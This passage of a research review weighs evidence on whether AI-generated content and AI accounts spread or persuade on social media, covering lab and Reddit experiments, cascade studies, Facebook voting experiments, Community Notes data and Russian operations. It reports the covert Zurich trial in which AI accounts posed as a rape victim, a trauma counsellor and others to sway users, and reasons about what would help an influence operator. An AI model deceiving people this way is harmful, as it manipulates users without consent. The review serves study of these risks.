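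In a small laboratory study, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant; in another, only one disagreed and the other two were supportive. On factual questions, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three disagreed. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the shifts were smaller and less consistent.

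Three opposing agents also supply more opposing arguments than one does, so this did not isolate the effect of the number of agents. Participants' own explanations may be more informative. When the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, many participants suspected coordination and held their original opinion more firmly. Some dismissed agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the only one that disagreed. If people on social media react similarly, a set of accounts that agrees too readily could be less persuasive than a single account with a good argument.

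### Awards from strangers

On a real platform, the operator's accounts usually start out as strangers. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested how much a friendly gesture from a stranger changes what people do on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they picked 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users. Some of these users received a one-dollar award, shown as a badge under the post, with a short message. The sender appeared to be either an ordinary user or a self-identified bot. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The two sender types and four messages made eight groups, and a ninth group received nothing.

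None of the eight kinds of award made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who won a lottery run by a bot wrote fewer contributions and fewer words than people who received no award, and their posts became less positive in tone. Posts attracted more votes after the people who wrote them had received moral praise from an account that appeared to be human, which was the only sign that awards improved how others responded.

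Even these few effects may be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They compared eight kinds of award with the control group on nine measures, making 72 comparisons. Three or four of these would appear significant by chance, and they found four. They also warn that the groups may have been too small to show a weak effect. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and larger groups found that awards increased activity, but Reddit has since changed its award system.

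The clearest result was that recipients were more likely to reply privately to an apparent human than to a bot, usually to say thanks. They also answered praise from an apparent human more often than news of a lottery win. So people noticed who had contacted them, and some were willing to start a conversation with a stranger they took to be a person. Oda and colleagues therefore caution that their findings may not extend to schemes that simulate human conversation, as a swarm would. An award is also a much weaker stimulus than an argument, and because each person received only one, the experiment could not detect reinforcement.

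### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The most widely reported trial of covert AI accounts took place on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. The university told The Washington Post (2025) that the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation.

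The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued the topic was important enough to justify it, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting. The lead researcher received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university later said the results would not be published.

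An archive of the comments survives because Reddit let the moderators release it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed its 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience. Some replies were generic, some drew on guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and some came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. The archive does not record which comment belongs to which group, so outsiders cannot tell whether tailoring replies to the poster helped. The accounts' publicly reported totals were 6 to 12 deltas each.

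Those deltas are hard to interpret. A delta records what someone was willing to say in a thread, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later. *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) also criticises the study for not controlling for trolls, deleted posts, the way the delta system works or other bots, so some of the AI replies may have persuaded other AI accounts. Visitors to r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. That difference may matter a lot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert arguments over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

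The episode provides even less evidence about synthetic consensus. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads received more than one. Nearly everyone who encountered the Zurich accounts in a discussion saw only one of them there, alongside replies from other users.

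## How far posts and influence travel on Twitter and Facebook

Experiments with fake accounts measure how people respond to messages they see directly. An operator who wants to change the views of a whole country also needs those people to affect others, either by sharing the post or by changing how a friend thinks or acts without sharing it. Researchers have studied sharing with records of who reposted what, and personal influence mainly with experiments on voting.

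### Most posts go no further

Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced 80,000 news stories and 540,000 YouTube videos that people posted on Twitter in November 2011. A new cascade began whenever someone posted a link that nobody they followed had posted before. About 95% of the news cascades and 96% of the video cascades included only the person who started them. News cascades averaged 1.2 people, and video cascades averaged 1.1.

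Large cascades accounted for only a small share of the adoption that Goel, Watts and Goldstein measured on Twitter and in five other online services, including a game and a paid telephone service. In every case, cascades of more than ten people contained less than 10% of all adopters. Between 94% and 99% of adopters had either started a cascade or were one step from someone who had.

The news stories also averaged 3.6 posts each, or about three separate cascades per story at 1.2 people per cascade. Most people who posted a story apparently found it somewhere other than in posts from accounts they followed, perhaps on the news site itself.

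A much larger study, *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), followed about a billion cascades from a year of tweets, starting in July 2011, that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites. The average cascade had 1.3 people, which implies a sharing rate R of about 0.23 by the formula for expected cascade size. Gleeson and colleagues found much higher rates, 0.46 and 0.90, in data that left out unshared posts. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

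If an operator's posts did as well as these, 10,000 of them would lead about 3,000 other people to share them and produce two or three cascades of at least 100 people. A million posts would produce about 250 cascades of at least 100 people, ten of which would grow to at least 1,000. But the average includes posts by celebrities and other accounts with large followings, so accounts set up for a campaign would probably do worse.

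### Broadcasts and chains

A post can become popular through a broadcast, in which thousands of people share it directly from one famous account, or through a chain, in which it passes through many small groups of friends. An operator therefore needs either access to a large audience or content that ordinary people keep passing on.

Goel and colleagues measured the difference with a quantity they call structural virality. It is the average distance between two people in a cascade, counted in steps along the links between sharers:

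structural virality = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs).

A cascade of ten people has 45 pairs. If nine people share directly from the original poster, nine pairs are one step apart and the other 36 are two steps apart, so the structural virality, or average distance between pairs, is (9 + 72)/45 = 1.8. If the ten people pass the post along a single line, it is about 3.7. A broadcast to 1,000 people still scores just under 2, while a line of 1,000 scores about 334. Depth, the number of steps from the original poster to the most distant sharer, is a simpler measure, but it can mislead because one long branch makes an ordinary broadcast look deep.

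The team calculated structural virality for the 219,855 cascades that reached at least 100 people. The median for pictures and videos was below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 people or more. Petitions had medians between 7 and 8 at every size, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings promote them. The median for news rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 people to just under 8 in the largest.

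The correlation between a cascade's size and its structural virality was only 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions, and essentially zero for pictures and videos. It should have been much higher if posts became popular mainly by passing from friend to friend. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest broadcast within a cascade. Individual cascades still varied widely, and one of those they drew had a structural virality of 34. Sharing on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, looks much the same. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a median structural virality of about 2 for Weibo cascades under 3,000 people.

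The largest cascades did not need an R above 1 either. Goel and colleagues simulated simple contagion among 25 million accounts, a few with up to a million followers. With an R of about 0.5, big cascades appeared roughly as often as they did on Twitter, because posts that were dying out occasionally reached an account with an enormous following. The simulation did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes in the real data. Even so, it suggests that one hugely popular AI-written post would be poor evidence that AI had made content self-sustaining, since the post might have reached one of these accounts.

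These measurements predate ranked feeds like X's For You page, which can give an unknown account a large audience that once required a share from someone famous. But an operator who relies on these feeds depends on how the platform chooses to rank posts.

### True and false news

*The spread of true and false news online*, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), is the best-known evidence that some content travels unusually far. They examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 about stories that fact-checkers had investigated. False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

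Large cascades tend to be deeper whatever they are about, so the greater depth of false news cascades does not by itself show that false news spreads differently, through long chains of individuals. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and the difference in shape disappeared. According to Stanford News (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by their cascades. Videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed from each other after the same matching, so the method can detect differences where they exist.

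Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and that false news differs mainly in being more infectious, meaning that people who see a false story are somewhat more likely to share it. This raises R and makes cascades larger and deeper. Similarly, AI-written posts would travel further than other posts from the same accounts only if readers were more willing to share them.

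Findings about the size of cascades are also more reliable than findings about their shape. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to guess whom each person got the post from. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 28,062 of Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's cascades with at least three people, 100 times each under each of nine sets of assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the new versions shared less than a fifth of their links with the original reconstruction.

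Depth, breadth and structural virality also changed with the method. DeVerna and colleagues found significant differences between methods in 122 of 135 comparisons of these measures' distributions. The number of sharers is the same under every method. Goel and colleagues' claims about shape were somewhat better supported, because users had credited a source in three-quarters of the reposts, and the researchers estimated that they had identified the right source in 95% of all cases.

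### Facebook before and after the 2020 election

Facebook records which copy of a post a user clicked to reshare, which removes most of this guesswork. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to study about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They also had view counts, which the Twitter studies lacked.

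Only 1.2% of these posts reached 100 reshares, and they received 54.5% of all views. The other 45.5% went to posts with fewer reshares, because there are so many of them. This suggests that posting in large volumes could reach many people, although the data comes from real users who already had friends and followers to see their posts.

On Facebook, as on Twitter, a large audience usually came from a broadcast. Organisations and public figures can run Pages, which can have any number of followers. A personal account can have at most 5,000 friends, and the median American adult user had 273. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24.4% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those from personal accounts.

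González-Bailón and colleagues classed posts as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated them false or Facebook had matched them to posts rated false. About 114,000 of these posts reached 100 reshares, and personal accounts had started 89% of them. They spread through longer, narrower chains than other posts of the same size and grew more slowly. They averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts that reached 100.

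The slower growth contradicts what Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found on Twitter, and the longer chains seem to contradict Juul and Ugander. Facebook's rules may explain the difference. At the time, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted content rated false, but it penalised personal accounts less. González-Bailón and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for the long chains, since people who wanted to spread false stories had lost much of their access to broadcasting. If they are right, the chains resulted from Facebook's penalties rather than from falsehood itself. They could not test this explanation because they had no comparable period without the penalties.

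The sharing of misinformation was also highly concentrated, with less than 1% of users accounting for most of it. These users tended to be older and more conservative than others. This estimate comes from a panel of recruited participants, because the main data did not show whether the same people appeared in different cascades. The figures also cover only posts that fact-checkers had rated or that Facebook had matched to rated ones, so other false posts might have spread differently.

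This concentration could help an operator, who would need to win over only a small group of enthusiastic sharers or could run accounts that behave like them. It also limits what extra content can achieve, because few other people will spread a false story that this group doesn't share.

### Votes that spread between friends

A shared post does not necessarily influence the people who see it. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes a Facebook experiment in which reshares exposed people to more political news without detectably changing their beliefs or opinions. People can also influence their friends through conversation or example, which leaves no record on the platform. Voting is a convenient way to study such influence in the United States because many states publish who voted, though not whom they voted for.

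*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment Facebook ran on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a "social" message at the top of their feed that reminded them to vote, linked to polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 people saw an informational version without the pictures of friends, and another 600,000 saw no message.

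Bond and colleagues then matched about 6 million of the users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social group than in the informational group, according to Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*. The informational message had no detectable effect compared with no message.

To measure indirect influence, the team compared people whose friends had received the social message with people whose friends had not. The Journalist's Resource reports their estimates as 60,000 extra votes from the message itself and another 280,000 through friends. The onward multiplier, the number of extra votes among friends for each vote gained directly, is therefore about 4.7 (280,000/60,000). Nearly all of this influence passed between close friends. The team identified close friends by how often they interacted on Facebook, and these friends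 probably also met in person.

James Fowler, one of the experimenters, argued in a release from UC San Diego that the network of friends changed behaviour more than the message did. A repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election supported him, though with a smaller multiplier. In Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, the combination of a banner and news-feed stories about friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend who was assigned the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by another 0.10 points. With about five close friends each, the multiplier is

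5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2.

Jones and colleagues estimated that the messages produced 90,000 extra votes nationwide directly and 180,000 through friends. The multiplier is much less certain than it appears from these round numbers, because the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect ran from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points. Even if the estimated effect on friends were exactly right, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1 to 17.

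The 2012 experiment also assigned the banner and the feed stories separately. Having close friends who were assigned the banner made people more likely to vote, but having close friends who were assigned the feed stories made no detectable difference. The two formats differed in more than placement, since only the banner had a button and a link to polling places. Still, influence operations mostly use ordinary feed posts, the format that had no measurable influence on friends in this experiment.

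Neither multiplier quite measures onward transmission, in which a persuaded person changes someone who never saw the message. In both elections Facebook assigned about 98% of users to the main message, so nearly all of the friends counted in the multipliers had been assigned it too. Two friends who both saw the banner may, for example, have talked about it and gone to vote together.

The influence may also have come from people the message had not persuaded. Most people who saw the banner would have voted anyway, but they could still click the button or mention the election to a friend. If only the newly mobilised voters had influenced their friends, each would have had to bring almost five others to the polls in 2010, which seems unlikely.

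### Canvassing one voter in a household of two

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of friends who saw the message themselves. For *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), the political scientist David Nickerson sent canvassers to homes with exactly two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then looked up whether the other resident, who had not come to the door, voted.

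People who open the door to strangers differ from people who don't, and their housemates may differ too, so Nickerson compared households that heard the voting appeal with households where someone had opened the door and heard a recycling appeal instead. In both cities, turnout among the housemates, whom the canvassers never met, rose about 60% as much as turnout among those who answered the door.

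| Experiment | Extra votes through friends or housemates for each vote gained directly | Had those people been assigned the message too? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2010 | 4.7 | Nearly all |
| Facebook, 2012 | 2 | Nearly all |
| Canvassing in two-person households | 0.6 | No |

Much of the difference between the last two rows arises because a person has several close friends but, in Nickerson's experiment, only one housemate who is registered to vote. In 2012, each close friend accounted for about 0.4 extra votes (0.10/0.24) per vote gained directly, which is not far from the 0.6 for a housemate.

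Nickerson measured only one step of influence, from one person to the other in a two-person household. This doesn't justify treating 0.6 as a sharing rate and concluding that each vote gained at the door eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 votes. That total would require the housemate to influence another person just as strongly, and that person to influence another, and so on.

### Why political views may spread less

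Turnout is close to an ideal case for personal influence. Most people already think they ought to vote, so a friend only has to remind them or offer them a lift, and hardly anyone argues for staying at home. Views on immigration or taxes do have opponents, so someone who has just changed their mind may have to defend the new view to friends who know the counterarguments. Zaller's resistance axiom suggests that politically informed friends will reject the view if it clashes with their leanings.

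Voting is also a definite act on a particular day, and other people can see it. A persuasive effect is often a shift of a few points on a scale, which may not change anything a person says in conversation. Friends also tend to agree about politics. If they already hold the view, there is nothing to pass on, and if they hold the opposite one, they may talk the persuaded person out of it. However, people discuss politics for months, not just on election day, so a view has more opportunities to spread than an intention to vote. The turnout multipliers therefore probably overstate how far political views spread, but they could also understate it.

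No well-known study has directly tested whether people persuaded by AI pass that influence on to others. Neither Dash and colleagues' experiment with AI-reworded posts nor the covert trial on r/ChangeMyView measured effects on participants' friends. Researchers could adapt Nickerson's design by having one member of each household discuss either a policy or an unrelated topic with a chatbot, then surveying the other members a week later.

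Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the chatbot moves its users by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If 60% of the change reached their housemates, as with turnout, the housemates would move by 1.8 points. An experiment would need about 3,000 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If only 10% reached them, the effect would be 0.3 points and each group would need about 109,000 households.

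## AI-generated misinformation on X

Researchers can measure the spread of AI-generated posts more easily than they can measure influence between friends, because X counts reposts, likes and views. Identifying which posts are AI-generated is harder. Most studies rely on Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, where users often point out that a post was made with AI.

Enrolled users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if people with differing views rate it helpful. X publishes all the notes and ratings, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of misleading posts, each with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

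### Which posts get a note

Posts with Community Notes are unusually popular. In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), the posts that note writers chose averaged 28,519 likes, compared with 6,089 for posts that other users had answered with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. Many false posts never get a note. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* reports that notes covered 20.5% of the X posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked.

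*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Only 3.3% displayed a note, and 84.4% had no note at all, published or unpublished. Many of these posts didn't need one, since Grok rated about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. But the 15.6% of posts with any note had received 33.6% of all likes, which again suggests that note writers concentrate on popular posts.

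According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Samples drawn from the notes from 2026 onwards will therefore partly reflect what a few bots are set up to look for.

A Community Note identifies AI-generated content only if the note's writer recognises it, which is much easier with images than with text. Studies based on these notes are almost entirely about images and video, and provide very little evidence about AI-written text, the cheapest kind of content to produce.

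In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 24.7 million posts about the American election from July to September 2024. Automatic detectors classed about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images. The figure for text is uncertain, because if the detector mislabelled just 1% of human-written posts, those errors would make up most of the 1.4%. The detector could also have missed a lot of AI text.

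### A modest advantage in sharing

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compares AI-generated posts with other misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. The revised version, with Demirel as a third author, covers 82,076 posts with Community Notes that users had rated helpful. The researchers used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to classify each post based on whether its note described AI-generated content. The model labeled 7.33% of the posts, or about 6,000, as AI-generated. Human coders agreed with its labels 92% of the time on average.

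The AI posts leaned towards entertainment and came from smaller accounts, with an average of 596,000 followers compared with 882,000 for the others. A direct comparison would therefore mix up the effect of the content with the effect of the audience. To separate them, the team fitted a regression of the form

log(expected reposts) = β₀ + β₁ × AI + controls,

where AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for any other. The controls include the type of media, the account's followers, age and verification status, and the month of posting. The percentage difference is e^β₁ − 1, so a β₁ of 0.15 means about 16% more reposts. AI-generated posts received about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more impressions, which are views of a post, including repeat views by the same person.

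The first version of the paper covered 91,452 posts and used a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify the notes. It reported that AI posts got 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more impressions. AI posts did better in both versions, but their advantage in likes nearly halved between versions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Most of the extra reposts may also come from a larger audience rather than a greater willingness to share. If reposts rise by 16% and impressions by 12%, reposts per view rise by only about 4% (1.16/1.12). Without the controls, AI posts got fewer reposts per 1,000 impressions than other posts (0.58 compared with 0.69). Reposts and impressions each increase the other, so these figures can't show which came first, and they are only weak evidence that people who see AI-generated misinformation are more willing to repost it.

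### Images and video through January 2026

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces a larger dataset called CONVEX, which pairs notes with the posts they describe. It contains 66,135 pairs about images and 86,131 about videos, from January 2021 to January 2026. It includes notes that X never displayed, so some of the posts may not be misleading. The team classified the media by combining keywords from the notes with judgements by Gemma 3.

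CONVEX also measures how often each kind of media goes viral. A post counts as viral if its reposts, likes and replies add up to more than those of 99% of image posts, or of video posts, in the same month. The virality share of a category is

V = (its share of viral posts) / (its share of all posts).

A value of 1 means that the category appears among viral posts as often as its overall frequency would predict.

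| Measure | AI-generated | Edited | Real but miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image pairs | 16.3% | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Share of video pairs | 12.8% | 9.3% | 75.6% |
| Virality share, images | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Virality share, video | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Median hours to first note, images | 11.7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Median hours to first note, video | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Real pictures and footage with false descriptions are still the largest category by far. An operator who wants a picture of a bombed street can often find a real one from another war instead of generating one. AI-generated content has been growing quickly, though, especially in video, where the number of notes jumped after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

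A virality share of 1.56 means that roughly 1.56% of AI images reached the top 1%, not that AI images got 56% more engagement. If AI images made up 16.3% of image posts in a typical month, they would make up about a quarter of the viral ones. Each monthly figure is based on only about 20 viral image posts, and CONVEX does not adjust for account size.

The definition of viral also favours posts that people like without sharing. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, likes outnumber reposts by about seven to one, so a post can enter the top 1% mostly through likes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts had an unusually high proportion of likes, while miscaptioned media drew relatively more replies and reposts. Since only reposts extend a cascade, the shares of posts counted as viral probably overstate how much further AI content travels from person to person.

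Evidence from other platforms is mixed. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that AI-written posts do better on LinkedIn, but those posts are not misinformation. On Instagram, *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) found that AI-generated election images had lower engagement, with a slight boost when they were also memes. Its published version, based on 239,526 images, concludes that being a meme predicts engagement better than being AI-generated does.

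*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a study of Reddit, appears to show a much larger effect. Image cascades labelled as both AI-generated and misinformation averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for misinformation alone. But larger cascades may have been more likely to get both labels. For example, if each post has a 10% chance of looking suspect and one suspect post is enough to label the whole cascade, a cascade of two posts gets the label 19% of the time and a cascade of 27 gets it 94% of the time.

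The shapes of these cascades are unreliable too. When Reddit recorded no source for a post, the team linked it to the previous post in time, which turns almost any group of posts into a chain. The posts labelled as AI-generated were about 3.6 years old on average, so many probably predate the popular image generators and are real pictures that the detector mislabelled. Individual posts labelled only as AI-generated had the lowest engagement. The Reddit study is therefore not good evidence that AI makes misinformation spread further.

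### Why engagement is a poor guide to persuasion

None of these studies measured what people believed before or after seeing a post. They can show that AI-generated posts with notes received somewhat more engagement than other posts with notes, but not whether AI generation caused the difference or whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

Selection in which posts users flag could alone produce a gap of this size. Suppose misleading posts spread equally well whether or not they are AI-generated, and that of 1,000 posts of each kind, 900 get 100 reposts each and 100 get 2,000 each. Users flag all the popular posts, but only 50% of the less popular non-AI posts and 40% of the less popular AI posts, because AI is harder to recognise. The flagged AI posts then average 513 reposts and the flagged non-AI posts 445, a difference of 15%.

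CONVEX shows some sign of such a bias, since AI-generated posts received fewer notes and got their first one later. But users rated notes on AI videos helpful more often than notes on miscaptioned videos (81% compared with 71%). A sample restricted to helpful notes would therefore include more of the less popular AI posts and lower the average for AI posts, so the bias could run in either direction.

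The delay might also give AI posts more time to spread before readers see a correction. This probably explains little of the gap, because *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement anyway.

People also like posts because they are funny or strange, so a like on a post does not show that it persuaded anyone. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, found 556 posts with AI-generated media in Community Notes data from December 2022 to September 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The most viewed images included a picture of Elon Musk, an imaginary Netflix restaurant and cats arranged to hide a message.

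Novelty may also have helped. Views of AI-generated media peaked in March 2023, when pictures of the Pope in a puffer jacket spread widely, just after the image generator Midjourney released a much better version. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the advantage persisted in most months through 2025, which suggests that novelty was not the whole explanation, because its effect should have faded as people got used to such images. However, each new generation of models may bring back some of the novelty.

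Drolsbach and Pröllochs had Gemma 3, rather than human readers, rate how believable the posts were. The model rated 77% of the AI posts low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. Posts it rated more believable received fewer likes and impressions, which fits the idea that people were often enjoying a picture rather than accepting a claim.

These ratings depend heavily on the model. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo rated a sample of 3,000 posts and put only 32% of AI posts and 30% of non-AI posts in the low category. Both models had the information that fact-checkers had found every post misleading. Human coders compared posts in pairs and agreed with Gemma 3 on 83% of the pairs, but that supports its ranking of posts more than the percentage it put in each category.

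The choice of model used to rate believability can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that only posts of at least medium believability persuade anyone, and that AI posts get 12% more views whatever their rating. Gemma 3 rates 23% of AI posts and 38% of other posts as at least medium, so an AI post would get about a third fewer potentially persuasive views, on average, than another post. GPT-4 Turbo rates 68% of AI posts and 70% of other posts that highly, so an AI post would get about 9% more.

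A post can influence people without being believable. The most viewed political videos in Corsi and colleagues' study included a montage of Donald Trump firing Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on COVID-19. A viewer who knows that the scene never happened may still come away thinking worse of Fauci. If a post isn't believable, that is good evidence that it won't convince people of something false, but weaker evidence that it won't change how they feel about a public figure.

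### What 16% more reposts adds

AI-generated posts were 7.33% of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire 16% difference in reposts, it raised total reposts of the flagged posts by only about 1.2% (0.0733 × 0.16). Including reposts they would have received anyway, the AI-generated posts accounted for about 8.5% of reposts and 10% of impressions.

The flagged posts averaged 1,404 reposts, while the ordinary tweets that Goel and colleagues followed averaged 0.3. If the 16% advantage also held for ordinary posts, it would raise their average to about 0.35 reposts, the sharing rate R from 0.23 to about 0.26, and the expected cascade from 1.30 people to 1.35, an increase of only 4%. Even for content with an R of 0.9, the same advantage would raise R only to 0.91, too little to make a cascade self-sustaining.

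Getting 12% more impressions per post gives an operator about as many impressions as publishing 112 posts instead of 100. If AI allows the operator to publish 1,000, the saving in production costs matters far more than the extra impressions per post, at least until readers can't pay attention to any more posts. But neither Drolsbach and Pröllochs nor Chrysidis and colleagues measured how much misinformation people would have seen without AI. Some AI-generated posts add to the total, while others replace posts the same account would have made anyway, such as an old photograph with a false caption.

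## State influence operations before and after generative AI

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to shape what a public believes or talks about. The posts in the Community Notes studies came from a wider range of accounts, many of them presumably run by people who only wanted attention. Governments ran influence operations long before language models existed, so researchers can compare campaigns from before and after text became easy to produce. The best-measured older campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter around the 2016 American election.

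### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary Americans on social media. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who also founded the Wagner mercenary group, financed it. Twitter later identified the agency's accounts, so researchers could look for posts from those accounts in real people's feeds.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied about 1,500 Americans who had answered the same survey questions at several points in 2016 and had let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected posts and retweets from the accounts these people followed and counted how many came from the agency. They could then check whether people with more of the agency's posts in their feeds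 had changed their views more than others.

One percent of users, about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of the exposures. Exposure was highest among people who called themselves strong Republicans, who had about nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats and independents did. In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of about four of the agency's posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as it was overall, the top 1% averaged about 280 of the agency's posts a day and everyone else averaged little more than one.

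Eady and colleagues found no detectable relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in people's positions on issues, polarisation or voting. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts. Strong Republicans would have accepted most of the agency's messages, but they already agreed with those messages and nearly all planned to vote for Donald Trump. The people whose votes could have changed saw little of the campaign.

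The study counted posts that appeared in feeds, and nobody knows how many of them people read. It covered only Twitter, though the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so some other difference between the groups could have offset a real effect. Any estimate of the effect of heavy exposure depends largely on those 15 or so people.

A sample of 1,500 also can't rule out small effects. Comparing how two groups of 750 people voted gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. Accounting for how people had planned to vote narrows this considerably, but no survey of this size could exclude a shift of less than one point, which was Trump's winning margin in each of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Still, to decide those states, the agency's posts would have had to sway undecided voters there, and most of the posts went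 to committed Republicans.

In a second Russian operation in 2016, the country's military intelligence service stole and leaked emails from Democratic politicians and officials, and American news organisations covered the contents for weeks. Those stories were among the 106 news posts a day in the average feed, so a count of posts from fake accounts omits this operation, which was probably the more widely seen of the two.

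### DCWeekly before and after AI

Language models became available to propagandists a few years later, and researchers could identify when one Russian-backed website, DCWeekly.org, began using them. The site looked like an American news outlet. In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed it as part of a larger propaganda network.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators began using AI. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people who read the later articles found them about as persuasive as others found the earlier ones.

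The operators therefore got twice as much text of similar quality. The experiment does not suggest that AI made the site's articles more convincing, and it could not measure how many people came across them in ordinary life. Doubling the output would have doubled the number of people persuaded if each new article found as many readers as the old ones had, but the extra articles would have persuaded hardly anyone if the site had a fixed set of regular visitors who read a few articles each.

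The comparison also covers only one site and has no control group, so a bigger budget or a busier news season could explain some of the growth. The persuasion result is less affected by this problem because it comes from an experiment.

Most of the articles were probably meant to make the site look like a real newspaper, not to persuade anyone. When a site publishes dozens of routine stories a day, a visitor who follows a link to one invented story about Ukraine will see the routine ones around it. If that was their purpose, AI mainly made it easier to make the site look real, and the number of people who saw the invented story depended on who posted the link.

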